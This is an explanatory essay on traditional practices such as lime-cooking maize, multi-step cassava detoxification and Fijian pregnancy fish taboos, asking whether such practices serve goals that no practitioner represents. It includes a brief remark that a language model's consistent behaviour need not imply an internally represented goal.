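# Adaptive cultural traditions whose rationale no practitioner understands

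## Practices that work although their users cannot say why

Some traditional practices protect people from a danger they do not mention when they explain the practice. In Mexico and Central America, for example, Native American cooks heat maize kernels in water with lime (calcium hydroxide); farther north they have mostly used lye strained from wood ash. This treatment, called nixtamalization, protects people who eat little besides maize from pellagra, a vitamin deficiency that causes diarrhoea, inflamed skin, dementia and eventually death. Cooks had probably been preventing the disease for some three thousand years before vitamins were discovered.

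Archaeologists infer that age from stone slabs for grinding cooked maize, which they take as the first sign of the treatment. The oldest slabs date from 1500 to 1200 BCE, according to Johnson and Marston (2019) in *The experimental identification of nixtamalized maize through starch spherulites*. The procedure has changed little. The review *Mycotoxins during the Processes of Nixtamalization and Tortilla Production* describes the classic version, in which the cook heats the kernels in lime water, steeps them overnight, pours off the liquid, washes away the excess lime and loosened hulls, and grinds the rest into dough for tortillas.

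Cooks cannot see how the alkali makes maize healthier. Maize contains niacin (vitamin B3), but most of it is held in chemical bonds that human digestion can hardly break. *Biological Properties of Vitamins of the B-Complex, Part 1* estimates that the body can use only about 25 to 30 percent of the bound niacin in cereals. Alkali breaks these bonds, and *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe* cites measurements of the niacin freed that range from 8 to 65 percent of the total. The body can also make a little niacin from the amino acid tryptophan, which maize lacks and beans supply, so people who eat beans with their maize have a second source. *Extrusion and nixtamalization conditions influence the magnitude of change in the nutrients* reports a line of research that instead attributes the benefit to a better balance of amino acids in treated maize, but on either account lime-cooked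 maize is the safer food.

In 1974 the anthropologist Solomon Katz, with M. Hediger and L. Valleroy, published a comparison of how Native American societies processed maize. Katz's later encyclopedia article *Cuisine, Evolution of* describes a one-to-one relationship in which the societies that both grew and ate a lot of maize always treated it with alkali from limestone, roasted mollusc shells or ash. In South America, by contrast, people grew maize widely but rarely treated it this way, as Bradley (2019) notes in *Innovative use of alkalis in the ancient Americas*, citing the 1974 study. They drank much of their maize as beer and otherwise lived on fish, potatoes, manioc and quinoa.

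According to Katz, Columbus brought maize back to Europe without the recipe for preparing it. Pellagra spread with the crop from Spain to Italy, France, central Europe, Romania and Turkey; the Spanish physician Gaspar Casal first described the disease in 1763. It also struck the American South, where sharecroppers lived on maize and, according to the Southern Foodways Alliance's *Malnourished*, fell ill because the recipe had been lost. In 1915 the physician Joseph Goldberger showed that the cause was something missing from a maize diet, not a poison in the grain. Chemists took another two decades to identify the missing substance as niacin, according to *Balancing NAD+ deficits with nicotinamide riboside*.

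For about a century and a half, from Casal to Goldberger, Europeans who ate maize knew of pellagra but never discovered the alkali treatment that prevents it. Katz attributes this to the slow onset of niacin deficiency, which keeps people from connecting the illness with how they cooked their maize months before. This is good evidence that the health benefit is hard to see, and that traditions do not always find such solutions.

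### What the cook is after

Cooks who have never heard of niacin still have reasons to treat maize with lime. Maize kernels have an unusually thick, tough hull, and McGee (2004), in *Alkaline Treatment*, writes that early maize-eaters developed the treatment to remove it, which works because alkali dissolves hemicellulose, one of the glues in plant cell walls. Johnson and Marston add that the treatment makes the dough more pliable and gives it a distinctive taste. Cooks can notice these effects within a day.

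Two terms help distinguish the cook's reasons for cooking maize in lime from the vitamin benefit. A practitioner's *proximate aim* is what he or she is trying to do, here perhaps to make good tortillas. The *function* of a practice is an effect that helps explain why the practice persists. (Philosophers disagree about which effects count as functions, a dispute that comes up later.) The proximate aim and the function may coincide, as when someone sharpens a knife to cut better, or they may be unrelated. A benefit need not be a function. Lime-cooked maize also provides calcium and carries less fungal toxin, but whether either effect ever helped to keep the custom going is an open question.

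Writers on maize easily slide from what nixtamalization did for people to why people practised it. Johnson and Marston say people used it for its biochemical improvements as well as its culinary ones, and Bradley says the Maya "somehow" discerned that a maize staple needs alkali. Both may be right, but their evidence is chemical and archaeological, so it shows how the treatment helped people and hardly anything about what they had in mind. Katz is more careful and writes that members of a society are often more conscious of making food palatable than of its nutritional significance. He is making a general remark about cuisine, though, and did not arrive at it by asking maize cooks.

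The kitchen reasons also complicate the one-to-one relationship between relying on maize and treating it. On one reading, societies that relied on untreated maize sickened, then gave up the crop or adopted their neighbours' recipe, so that only the maize cultures that treated it remained. In that case, preventing pellagra is part of why the custom exists. On another reading, people who eat maize every day have more tough hulls to remove and more dough to shape than people who eat it occasionally, and would use more lime even if it did nothing for their health. The South American contrast fits both readings, since people who drink their maize as beer need neither the niacin nor the dough. The treatment also loses about 15 percent of the maize's dry matter, according to *Processing of whole maize*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, though good dough may be enough to justify that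 loss. The comparison of societies is therefore much better evidence that the practice is useful than that it persisted because it prevents pellagra.

### Learning from others

A population can acquire a useful practice without its members ever working out why it is useful. The best-developed explanation comes from the theory of *cultural evolution*, which is change in what a population does and believes as people learn from others and copy some variants more than others. Three of its leading theorists, the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson, ask whether a practice is *adaptive*, meaning that it improves the survival, health or reproduction of those who follow it.

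Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue against the view, which they trace to John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, that humans live almost everywhere because they are clever enough to work out local causes and effects for themselves and then pass on the results. They cite the Franklin expedition, whose well-equipped crews became trapped at King William Island in the Arctic in 1846 and all died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a millennium. They also cite the Polar Inuit of Greenland, who went without kayaks and bows for some forty years after an epidemic in the 1820s killed their older, knowledgeable members. The survivors remembered kayaks and bows but could not work out how to make them. Visitors from Baffin Island brought the skills back in about 1862, and the Polar Inuit took them up at once.

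People who cannot invent what they need have to copy it, and the theory is largely about whom they copy. In *payoff-biased copying*, a learner imitates those who visibly do better, without knowing which of their habits is responsible. Boyd and colleagues give the example of an uncle whose bow shoots farther than yours. His bow is thicker, tapers less, and has differently plaited sinew. You copy all three features, although only the plaiting matters. Copying the other two adds noise, but better plaiting still spreads as long as it goes with more power. *Prestige-biased copying* uses a cue that is easier to observe, the respect that other people show someone. *Conformist copying* means doing what most people around you do, which is sensible when the problem is too hard to solve alone and most of the others have inherited a decent solution.

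Nobody has to invent much at a time. A learner can combine the best local bowyer's design with a neighbouring hunter's plaiting and end up with a better bow than either of them makes. Small changes are also more likely than large ones to improve a design that already works, so improvements accumulate over generations.

The West Greenland kayak keel was developed by people who only partly understood what they were doing. Hunters there could not fire guns from their kayaks, which veered off course as soon as they put down the paddle. In 1824 a respected hunter, Jens Reimer, fixed a half-submerged plate to his stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. It worked badly. Younger men copied him anyway, made poor rudders, and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, where they turned out to steady the boat well enough to shoot. Fifty years of small improvements followed. Reimer knew what he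 wanted but had the wrong design, and the younger men got nearer to the right one while trying to avoid looking foolish. Still, everybody could see the benefit once the boats ran straight. It is harder to explain how copying could preserve a benefit nobody can see, such as niacin, and that explanation needs a model.

The way people learn helps explain why steps with no visible purpose survive. Boyd and colleagues cite experiments in which an adult opens a puzzle box using both necessary and useless actions. Children copy all of them, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones. Boyd and colleagues add that adults in small-scale societies seldom give young learners causal explanations and tend to discourage their questions. They acknowledge that the same readiness to copy leads people to adopt bad practices along with good ones. A custom's age and popularity are therefore weak evidence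 that it does any good, and each case needs its own evidence.

### How, that and why

Boyd and colleagues conclude from this evidence that people depend on tools, beliefs and behaviours and "often do not understand why" these are adaptive. Their examples of shipwrecks and lost kayaks do not establish that by themselves, because being unable to invent something is different from being unable to explain it, and only the second is relevant here. A hunter who could never have invented the Inuit bow may understand perfectly well what the sinew along its back is for once someone has taught him to make one.

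A procedure is *causally opaque* when its steps do not reveal to its users why they work. A procedure can be opaque with respect to one effect but not another. Cooking maize with lime is fairly transparent as a way of removing hulls, since the cook can watch them slip off, but thoroughly opaque as a way of preventing pellagra.

A person can be very skilled at a practice without knowing that it has a certain effect, or why it does. Montenegro-Benthancourt, Glesener and colleagues (2024), in *Practices of maize handling and nixtamalization to reduce fungal toxin exposure*, surveyed 33 households in rural Guatemala, all of which made their tortillas or tamales from lime-treated maize. The households seem to judge the amount of lime by eye. They boiled the maize for an average of one hour and steeped it for a median of eight hours, and most were within the times the researchers recommend for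 breaking down aflatoxin, a fungal poison that causes liver cancer. The FAO text describes cooks with similar skill, who use less lime and heat for freshly harvested grain and more of both for old, dry grain. The Guatemalan survey does not cover what the households think the lime is for.

People can know that a practice works without knowing why, and this is the most serious problem for careless versions of the argument. Suppose a grandmother tells her family that people who eat maize without lime get sick. She knows no chemistry and could not say why lime helps. But if she uses it because she knows it helps, then her aim is health, just as it is for someone who takes aspirin without knowing how it works. It is easy to show that practitioners cannot explain a practice, as no maize cook could before the twentieth century, but much harder to show that they did not have the benefit in mind.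 Anthropologists who work on cassava, another staple that is dangerous without the right processing, have had to face the same difficulty.

### The argument

Whether a practitioner has a benefit in mind matters because of a more general conclusion that these cases seem to support. A *represented goal* is an inner state that specifies an end and, together with information about the world, guides the choice of means. The cook who adds lime because this year's grain is old and its hulls are stubborn has one, and its content is soft kernels. *Goal-like behaviour* is behaviour that reliably produces an end, whether or not anything represents that end. The argument from tradition then runs:

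1. The practice serves an end.
2. Serving that end helps explain why the practice persists.
3. No practitioner represents that end as the reason for the practice.

Therefore goal-like behaviour can exist without a represented goal.

The second premise excludes luck. If lime-cooking survived purely for the sake of the dough, its effect on pellagra would be an accident, and there would be little temptation to speak of a goal. The suggestion that people keep up the practice partly *because* it protects them, without knowing that it does, makes the behaviour look purposeful.

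A single exception breaks the third premise. Perhaps most cooks think only of tortillas, while a few healers or old women know that lime keeps people well and everybody else defers to them. A few people would then understand the purpose after all, and the practice would be more like a factory whose workers do not know what the product is for. Similarly, someone may have noticed the benefit long ago, set up the custom on purpose and died without passing on the reason. Practitioners today would be genuinely ignorant of the benefit, but the custom would still have been designed to produce it. Interviews with living practitioners can test whether such healers exist. They are much less useful for ruling out a forgotten inventor, and for maize no record reaches back that far.

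The conclusion is relevant to artificial intelligence. Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to present a character with its own values and manner. Such a *trained character* may competently pursue an end, such as keeping users safe, across many conversations. If goal-like behaviour can exist without a represented goal, this consistency does not by itself show that anything in the model represents that end.

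## Cassava processing and what its practitioners know

Cassava, also called manioc, is a starchy root from the Amazon that more than half a billion people now eat as a staple. Many varieties contain enough cyanide to kill. Badly prepared roots may cause vomiting within hours, and years of eating slightly underprepared ones may cause goitre or nerve damage in people who never felt ill after a meal. Untreated maize harms people only slowly, whereas cassava can harm them quickly or slowly, and the same processing protects against both. Researchers can therefore ask separately what cooks know about each kind of harm.

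### How the root produces cyanide

An intact cassava root contains almost no free cyanide. Nearly all of it sits inside *linamarin*, a compound of sugar and a cyanide-bearing molecule. (A close relative, lotaustralin, accounts for about 5 percent of such compounds in cassava, according to *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava*.) The linamarin lies in compartments inside the cells, while *linamarase*, the enzyme that breaks it down, lies in the cell walls. Grating or chewing tears the cells and brings them together. Schrenk, Bignami and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, describe what happens next. Linamarase splits off the sugar and leaves acetone cyanohydrin, which then falls apart and releases hydrogen cyanide:

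linamarin + water → glucose + acetone cyanohydrin

acetone cyanohydrin → acetone + hydrogen cyanide

One gram of linamarin yields 109 mg of hydrogen cyanide. The lethal dose for humans is between 0.5 and 3.5 mg of cyanide per kilogram of body weight, so at the low end 30 mg could kill a 60 kg adult. Less than 200 g of raw root would supply that much if the root held 160 mg of cyanide per kilogram, which is not unusual.

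Cooks can use the same reactions to remove the poison. Linamarin dissolves in water, so washing carries some of it away. Crushing the root lets the enzyme turn the rest into cyanohydrin and then into hydrogen cyanide, which evaporates. Boiling a whole root works less well, because the enzyme breaks down in the heat before it reaches most of the linamarin. Fermentation helps break the cells open, but it also makes the cassava acidic, and cyanohydrin is stable in acid.

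### From root to bread

The Tukanoans, a group of indigenous peoples in the Colombian Amazon, live mainly on bitter cassava, the name for the plant's toxic varieties. The anthropologist Darna Dufour has studied them since the 1970s and did most of the original research on how they process it. Joseph Henrich draws on her work to describe the procedure in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), and the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints his description.

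The women scrape the skin off the roots and then grate them, which removes little cyanide by itself but lets the enzyme reach the linamarin. Next they wash the pulp and separate it into liquid, starch and fibre. The water carries dissolved linamarin and cyanohydrin out of the solids. The women drink this liquid after boiling it, which drives off hydrogen cyanide. The starch and fibre have to stand for two more days, while they ferment and more of the remaining linamarin breaks down. The women then bake the mixture into flat bread, and the heat drives off remaining hydrogen cyanide.

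Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at each stage. It fell every time until only a negligible amount was left, according to the summary by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* A Brazilian study, *Total cyanide quantification in processing stages of cassava flour*, followed a similar but simpler process for making dry flour:

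| Stage | Cyanide (mg HCN per kg) | Fall since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh root | 160 | |
| After grinding | 149 | 7% |
| After pressing | 68 | 54% |
| After roasting | 5 | 93% |

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, allows 10 mg of cyanide per kilogram of cassava flour. A cook who stopped after pressing would have removed more than half the cyanide, but the food would still contain nearly seven times the limit. Grinding looks almost useless in these figures, but it is the step that exposes the linamarin to the enzyme. Someone who judged each step only by what it visibly removed might well skip grinding.

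The dry flour ended up below the cyanide limit without days of soaking or standing, so cassava can be made safe without a wait like the Tukanoans', at least when the roots start at 160 mg. Whether the Tukanoans need their two-day wait to make the bread harmless depends on how toxic the roots are and how thoroughly the women wash and bake them.

The same study tracked roots that were soaked in water and then made into flour. The roots started at 321 mg and still had 297 mg after one day of soaking. After four days they had 64 mg, and the finished flour had 9 mg. Nearly all the benefit of soaking came after the first day, which is important for the African cases below.

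### Why people grow the toxic kind

The Tukanoans could avoid much of this trouble, since they also have varieties with little cyanide. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why “Bitter” Cassava?*, compared yields in ten Tukanoan gardens and one control garden, and found that the toxic varieties produced more. They think the most likely reason is better resistance to disease or insects.

*Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, a later chapter by Wilson and Dufour (2017), reports that Tukanoan women choose cassava varieties mainly for the food they want to make from them, such as bread, not for their yields. It attributes this to earlier growers having already selected varieties that yield enough, so women today don't need to worry about yield. High yields may thus help explain why toxic cassava became the staple, even if they are not the main reason women plant it now.

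Taste may also be part of it, since Mercier and Morin write that toxic varieties are sweeter than the others once processed. In an interview with Caballero-Arias (2025), *Un recorrido por la antropología de la alimentación y la nutrición*, Dufour compared cassava to tomatoes, where some people want one sort for sauce and another for salad. She said that growers can clearly tell their varieties apart, but that researchers do not fully understand what drives the distinction.

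Tukanoan women know a great deal about cassava. *Tukanoan Women and the Management of Intraspecific Diversity in Manihot Esculenta* credits them with the largest number of cassava varieties on record, and traces how they pass plants and knowledge through their marriage and kinship networks. They may not know about one particular effect of their processing, however.

### Henrich's argument

Henrich argues that a girl learning the procedure will rarely have seen anyone with cyanide poisoning, because the procedure works. Even if it worked badly and swollen necks were common, she would have trouble linking them to cassava, which most people would have eaten for years with no apparent effect.

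He then imagines a Tukanoan mother who decides to find out which steps are necessary. Because raw bitter cassava tastes bitter, she concludes that the processing is meant to remove the taste. Boiling does that, and it also prevents the diarrhoea, stomach trouble and vomiting of acute poisoning, so her simpler method seems to work. It also saves her a lot of time, since Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of the day detoxifying cassava. Years or decades later, her family begins to show signs of chronic poisoning.

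Henrich concludes that the steps are causally opaque and that people who trust the inherited procedure will do better here than people who trust their own judgement. He credits the procedure to generations of people who learned from healthier and more successful neighbours, a kind of payoff-biased copying.

Henrich's explanation requires that the cyanide left after boiling be harmful, and the evidence on low doses is patchy. Schrenk and colleagues, advising the European Food Safety Authority, decided that there were too few data to set a safe level for long-term exposure. Chen and Wu (2024), in *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*, have since estimated the harm in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They used an earlier study's finding that each additional milligram of cyanide per kilogram of household flour is associated with a score 0.19 points lower on a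 test of children's cognitive ability. At the median level in their model, about 12.5 mg per kilogram and only slightly above the Codex limit, the estimated loss is 2.4 points. The figure rests on a single study of poor households, where other things could also hold a child back. But if it is roughly right, it strongly supports Henrich, because no parent could notice a loss of two or three points, let alone trace it to the flour.

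Henrich invented the mother in his story. The story shows convincingly that one person experimenting in one kitchen would be unlikely to discover the chronic danger, but it does not report what any Tukanoan woman believes the procedure is for.

### Cassava in Africa

In a passage quoted on the blog The Scholar's Stage, Henrich uses Africa to test whether people could work out cassava processing for themselves. The Portuguese took cassava from South America to West Africa at the start of the seventeenth century, but not the Amazonian methods of preparing it. The crop spread quickly because it does well in poor, dry soil. Hundreds of years later, chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem in Africa. Henrich finds no sign of it among the societies in the Americas that have long relied on bitter cassava. Some African groups have developed effective processing methods, but these are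 spreading slowly.

The most dramatic illness involved is *konzo*, a permanent paralysis of both legs that mainly affects women and children. It is hard to class as acute or chronic poisoning because it comes on suddenly, but in people who have been living on little besides bitter cassava. The closest look at how it arises is *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, by Banea, Poulter and Rosling. In 1989 they interviewed and observed women in Bandundu, a region of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo where konzo was common, and in neighbouring Bas-Zaire, where there had been no outbreaks.

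Women in both regions soaked cassava roots in ponds or rivers before drying or cooking them. In Bas-Zaire they soaked them for at least four nights. Families in Bandundu had once soaked theirs for four or five. In 1975 a new highway from Kinshasa, the capital, reached Bandundu and brought traders with lorries, who asked for roots soaked for only two or three nights because longer soaking made them softer and they broke up on the road. Women who needed cash cut the soaking to one or two nights. Most families also ate these roots themselves in the dry season, though few women admitted it in individual interviews and the researchers learned of it mainly from group discussions.

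This complicates Henrich's comparison. The people of Bandundu already had a good method, and they got konzo after giving it up when a road and a market made it expensive to keep.

Hans Rosling, one of the three researchers, had seen something similar in 1981, when he was a young doctor investigating an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique. A reader quotes his account from *Factfulness* in a comment on Mercier and Morin's article. Everyone there had always known that cassava needed three days of processing, so nobody had ever heard of anyone being poisoned or seen the disease that unprocessed roots cause. That year the harvest was terrible and the government was paying record prices for processed cassava. Poor farmers sold all they had, came home hungry, and ate unprocessed roots straight from the field.

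Comparing whole continents also brings in differences other than processing. Drought raises the amount of cyanide in the roots, and the body needs sulphur-containing amino acids from protein to detoxify cyanide, as Chen and Wu explain. Tukanoans get protein from the fish and game that men bring home, but a poor Congolese family in a dry year may have very little besides cassava, and could fall ill from flour that better-fed people would tolerate. Henrich's comparison still shows that people can adopt cassava without also adopting good processing, but konzo is poor evidence of how hard good processing is to discover.

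The Zairean research supports him on causal opacity better than the history does. In 1990 Banea and colleagues asked two women in a konzo-affected village to process roots of the most bitter local variety using three common shortcuts. Whole roots soaked for one night and then dried for four days gave flour with 115 mg of cyanide per kilogram. Roots soaked for one night, then pounded into small pieces and dried, gave 26 mg. Pounded pieces from roots soaked for two nights gave 185 mg.

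Roots soaked for two nights thus ended up with seven times as much cyanide as roots soaked for one. The researchers had expected the opposite, and could explain the result only by measuring the different compounds separately. After two nights the roots were soft enough for the women to squeeze out most of the water by hand, so the pieces dried within a day, and the linamarin then stopped breaking down. The tougher one-night roots stayed damp, so the enzyme had more time to break down the linamarin. A woman who reasoned that the longer of the two shortcuts was safer would therefore have chosen the more dangerous one. Banea and colleagues suggest that the advice for regions like Bandundu may be as simple as "Stick to grandmother's methods."

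### The taste of the bread

Mercier and Morin accept that culture passes on techniques that one person could hardly invent, but they object to the idea that people copy them blindly. The early steps of cassava processing make the cassava less bitter and prevent violent sickness, so anyone can see why they are worth the effort. Only the wait at the end seems to require faith, and Mercier and Morin suspected it might have a simpler reason.

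Dufour said by email that the wait improves the fermentation, which gives the bread a more sourdough taste and a more bread-like texture that Tukanoans prefer. People often commented on how well a woman made her bread. Dufour also described the wait as "costly in time, but not effort", since the women only have to leave the mixture alone. In her interview with Caballero-Arias, she said that Tukanoans judge women to some extent by the food they bring to communal meals, especially their cassava bread, and that the women take pride in making it well.

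This is a good answer to the idea that the wait looks pointless to those who do it, but a less complete answer to Henrich's story about the mother. Mercier and Morin write as though the Tukanoans boil their cassava and then leave it to rest, whereas Henrich describes them boiling the liquid and resting the starch and fibre. His imaginary mother replaces most of the procedure with boiling, a much bigger change than skipping the wait. This saves her hours of hard work, and the taste of sourdough alone does not explain why real women do not do the same.

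The demand for flat bread probably explains why people keep processing cassava this way. A woman whose family expects bread has to grate the roots and separate the pulp whether or not she is worried about cyanide. If she tried boiling the roots instead, she would notice at dinner that she had not made bread.

The staple food of Bas-Zaire seems to have protected people there from konzo. They ate *chikwangue*, a paste wrapped in leaves and steamed, which requires soft, well-soaked roots. Banea and colleagues think this is probably one reason nobody there shortened the soaking, along with better market access and less severe poverty. In Bandundu, people ate a porridge of dried flour, which can be made from roots that have barely soaked. Women in Bas-Zaire could avoid konzo without knowing about it, as long as they kept soaking the roots enough to make *chikwangue*.

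Mercier and Morin concede that the taste for sour bread may be acquired. Dufour called it a strong cultural preference, and people everywhere tend to like the food they grew up with. Perhaps Tukanoans first let their cassava ferment because everybody else did, and came to like the result. Mercier and Morin propose giving people from various cultures bread made with and without fermentation to see whether they reliably prefer the fermented kind.

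The experiment would be cheap and worth doing, but it could not settle why Tukanoans let the mixture stand. If strangers preferred the fermented bread, taste would be enough to explain the wait, though better health might still have helped the practice spread. If they did not, the Tukanoan preference would look acquired, and people can acquire a taste that does nothing for their health. Finding communities that make the same bread from harmless varieties would help more. If they let the mixture stand just as long, the wait is probably about flavour. If only communities with toxic roots do so, protection from cyanide is more likely to be part of the reason.

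If Mercier and Morin are right about the taste, the women wait for the flavour and may still not understand the health benefit. Their reply makes it more plausible that no practitioner thinks of long-term health as the reason for the wait, but less certain that long-term health helps explain why the wait persists. Henrich can accept that the women care about flavour, since he says in the same chapter that people acquire tastes from one another. If families who liked sour bread were healthier and others picked up the taste from them, the women would be waiting for the sake of the bread, and protection from cyanide would still be part of the explanation.

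### What growers say about the poison

Neither Henrich nor Mercier and Morin quote a Tukanoan woman about the poison. Mercier and Morin write that the Tukanoans don't know the chemical reactions involved, but the Tukanoans could still know that the root is poisonous. Dufour's remark about people praising good bread is evidence of what they valued, but they may have had other things in mind too. She also told Caballero-Arias that she had not seen Tukanoan women worry much about days without food, but that she had not known the language well enough. She might have missed worries about poison just as easily.

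Other growers in the region know that their cassava is poisonous. Rival, in *Amazonia's Cassava and Manioc Through Historical Times*, recalls a 2009 trip up the Rio Negro in Brazil with Omari, a Waorani woman from Ecuador who grew only sweet cassava at home. Their host, Armenia, took them to her parents' farm and told Omari that the roots there were poisonous. Omari plainly did not believe it. She dug one up, scratched the skin and went to taste it, and Armenia shouted at her to stop because she would fall gravely ill and might die. The family said that their parents or grandparents had learned to grow and prepare this cassava from native Amazonians during the rubber boom. Rival wrote the story down largely from memory some fifteen years later, and Armenia's family are not Tukanoans. Still, the Tukanoans had grown such roots for far longer, on another part of the same river system, and it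 would be surprising if they had not noticed the danger.

Evidence from Africa is similar. An article published by Tudor Rose cites a study in which women in sub-Saharan Africa preferred toxic cassava because it discourages thieves, which makes sense only if both the women and the thieves know about the poison. Women in Bandundu clearly knew that roots soaked too briefly cause dizziness, headaches, vomiting and diarrhoea within hours, but they sometimes ate them anyway because they were poor and in a hurry.

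Preventing acute poisoning is a bad example of a benefit that nobody has in mind. Where researchers have recorded what growers say or know, the growers understand that badly prepared bitter cassava makes people sick, and they prepare it properly partly to prevent this.

Chronic poisoning is a much better example. Even in Bandundu, where people could see neighbours who had lost the use of their legs, it was health staff and local authorities who told the women that short soaking was the suspected cause. A slow decline over decades, or the loss of a couple of points on a cognitive test, would be far harder to connect with food. Most people who have protected their families from such harm very likely never knew they were doing so.

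A person can aim at something broader than the harms she knows about, which complicates the case. Suppose a Tukanoan woman believes that the root is full of poison, and lets the starch and fibre stand for two days to get the last of it out. She has never heard of chronic poisoning and fears only that someone will be sick tonight, but if she removes the poison, she prevents the chronic harm as well. That would not be goal-like behaviour without a represented goal, because her goal of removing the poison is enough to guide her to the right result. If she waits only because she wants sour, springy bread, her reasons have nothing to do with poison. Somebody could ask Tukanoan women whether bread made without the wait would be dangerous or only dull. If they said dull, researchers would still need to show that protection from cyanide, and not just the taste of the bread, has helped to keep the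 custom going.

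## Food taboos and spices that may act like medicine

On Yasawa Island in Fiji, pregnant and breastfeeding women refuse several kinds of seafood that other villagers eat, including moray eel and turtle, which are local delicacies. These animals are also among the most likely to cause fish poisoning, so the custom may protect the women. Researchers have asked women there what would happen if they broke these taboos. Joseph and Natalie Henrich studied the taboos in three villages where people live mainly on yams, cassava and reef fish. In *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (2010), they conclude that the taboos evolved culturally to protect women and their babies.

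### The fish that women refuse

The danger is *ciguatera*, the most common kind of fish poisoning. The toxins come from a single-celled organism that lives among seaweed on dead coral, and they build up in larger fish that eat smaller ones. Victims get diarrhoea, aching joints and a reversal of hot and cold, so that cool water seems to burn. The illness is occasionally fatal, and the toxins can harm a foetus or reach a baby through breast milk. Only a laboratory test can distinguish a toxic fish from a safe one, and most fish of the risky species do no noticeable harm.

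In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 percent had suffered fish poisoning at least once. The worst symptoms lasted about a week on average, and milder ones about a month. Villagers still eat the risky species. The article's supplement, *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for the Evolution of Cultural Adaptations*, reports that species taboo for pregnant women made up 17 percent of the weight of seafood that local men speared on twelve Saturdays. A woman who observes the taboos therefore gives up a good deal of protein.

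The researchers asked mothers about a checklist of 17 foods, which included toxic sea animals, harmless ones and ordinary staples. At least 87 percent of the 70 women who answered said that moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle were taboo during pregnancy. Fewer than 5 percent said the same of cassava, yams, fruit or shellfish. When women listed forbidden foods in their own words, most also named red snapper, a notorious carrier of ciguatera, but none named any of the seven fish that the men speared most often, so they were clearly not avoiding fish in general.

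Some of the taboos relax after birth. Among 61 women asked about breastfeeding, only 52 percent tabooed shark and 30 percent turtle. Henrich and Henrich suggest that these two are the least toxic of the five and that nursing mothers need more food, but admit they thought of this explanation after seeing the results.

### Do the taboos prevent poisoning?

Hardly anyone on Yasawa ignores the taboos, so the researchers could not easily compare women who observe them with women who don't. Instead, they asked 75 women about their 269 pregnancies and every fish poisoning they could remember, and compared how often the same women were poisoned at different times in their lives.

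| Period of a woman's life | Poisonings per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Adulthood, neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 | |
| Whole of pregnancy | 0.043 | 39% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 | 31% |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 | 61% |

The article's main figures, reductions of 30 percent in pregnancy and 60 percent during breastfeeding, correspond to the last two rows. The last 28 weeks of pregnancy are a fairer test of the taboos' effect than the whole pregnancy, because in the first three months many women are disgusted by the smell of any fish and would avoid it even without the taboos.

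These rates imply a modest benefit for each woman. The average woman spent 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding, so the lower rates would spare her about 0.07 poisonings during pregnancy and 0.20 during breastfeeding, or roughly one poisoning for every three or four women. Across the whole sample, that means about nine poisonings during pregnancy instead of the fourteen expected at the ordinary rate, and about ten during breastfeeding instead of twenty-five. A few forgotten episodes would change the pregnancy figure a lot, and women may be reluctant to report that a fish they were not supposed to eat made them ill while pregnant.

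Henrich and Henrich caution that something else about pregnancy and breastfeeding may lower the rates. But they note that breastfeeding women crave fish and need more food, which should expose them to more poison, and that pregnant women are more susceptible to toxins. These are good reasons to doubt that pregnancy and breastfeeding alone explain the drop, but they do not show that the taboos cause it.

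A better test would be to look at which fish made women ill. Villagers most often blamed their latest poisoning on barracuda, red snapper, rock cod and moray eel, all of which are taboo in pregnancy. If the taboos caused the drop, poisonings from these four should almost disappear during pregnancy, while poisonings from permitted fish should continue much as before. If both kinds fell equally, women might just be eating less fish. Poisonings in late pregnancy fell by only 31 percent, which is a little surprising if women gave up the four fish blamed most often. Pregnant women's greater susceptibility may explain this, or some of them may eat the taboo fish anyway.

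Even a clear result would apply only to the mothers, because the study did not measure whether their babies were healthier, which is the benefit that would matter most.

### How women learn the taboos

When the researchers asked women how they had learned the taboos, 77 percent mentioned their mothers, 61 percent their grandmothers and 37 percent their mothers-in-law. Only 4 percent mentioned direct experience, and all of those women had also learned from other people.

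In two of the villages, Teci and Dalomo, 31 percent also mentioned elders and 23 percent mentioned *yalewa vuku*, or "wise women". Villagers largely agree on who these women are and respect them for their knowledge of medicinal plants, childbirth and babies. One woman received 60 nominations, nearly twice as many as the runner-up. Women were more likely to receive nominations if they were older or were known for their knowledge of plants.

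This roughly fits Henrich and Henrich's theory. A girl first learns the taboos from her family, who are close by and want her children to be healthy. If respected women outside the family follow different taboos, she may then copy them instead (prestige-biased copying). Without some correction like this, mistakes would accumulate as mothers taught daughters, and the taboos would gradually stop matching the fish that are dangerous.

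In the third village, Bukama, nobody mentioned wise women and only 8 percent mentioned elders, yet the taboos were the same except for the one on octopus. Henrich and Henrich suspect that a luxury hotel, which opened in 1992 and employs about three-quarters of Bukama's adults, has shifted respect from traditional knowledge to business success. If so, they expect Bukama's taboos to drift over the next few generations. That prediction is a proper test of the theory. For now, the evidence that wise women matter comes from about ten women in two villages. It shows whom the women learned from, but not whether the wise women corrected anything their mothers had taught them.

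### Why some harmless foods are taboo

Fewer women have taboos against foods that are safe, or that villagers know how to make safe. During pregnancy, 37 percent avoid octopus, 20 percent avoid porcupine fish and 19 percent avoid freshwater eel. About a fifth avoid the meat of land animals, by which nearly all of them mean pork.

Henrich and Henrich think that women who are unsure whether freshwater eels are taboo extend the moray taboo to them. Villagers do judge the two eels to be very similar. Women who tabooed freshwater eels also agreed with the majority about the other foods less often than everyone else did (87 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent), as one would expect if they had been taught the taboos less thoroughly and were working out the rest themselves.

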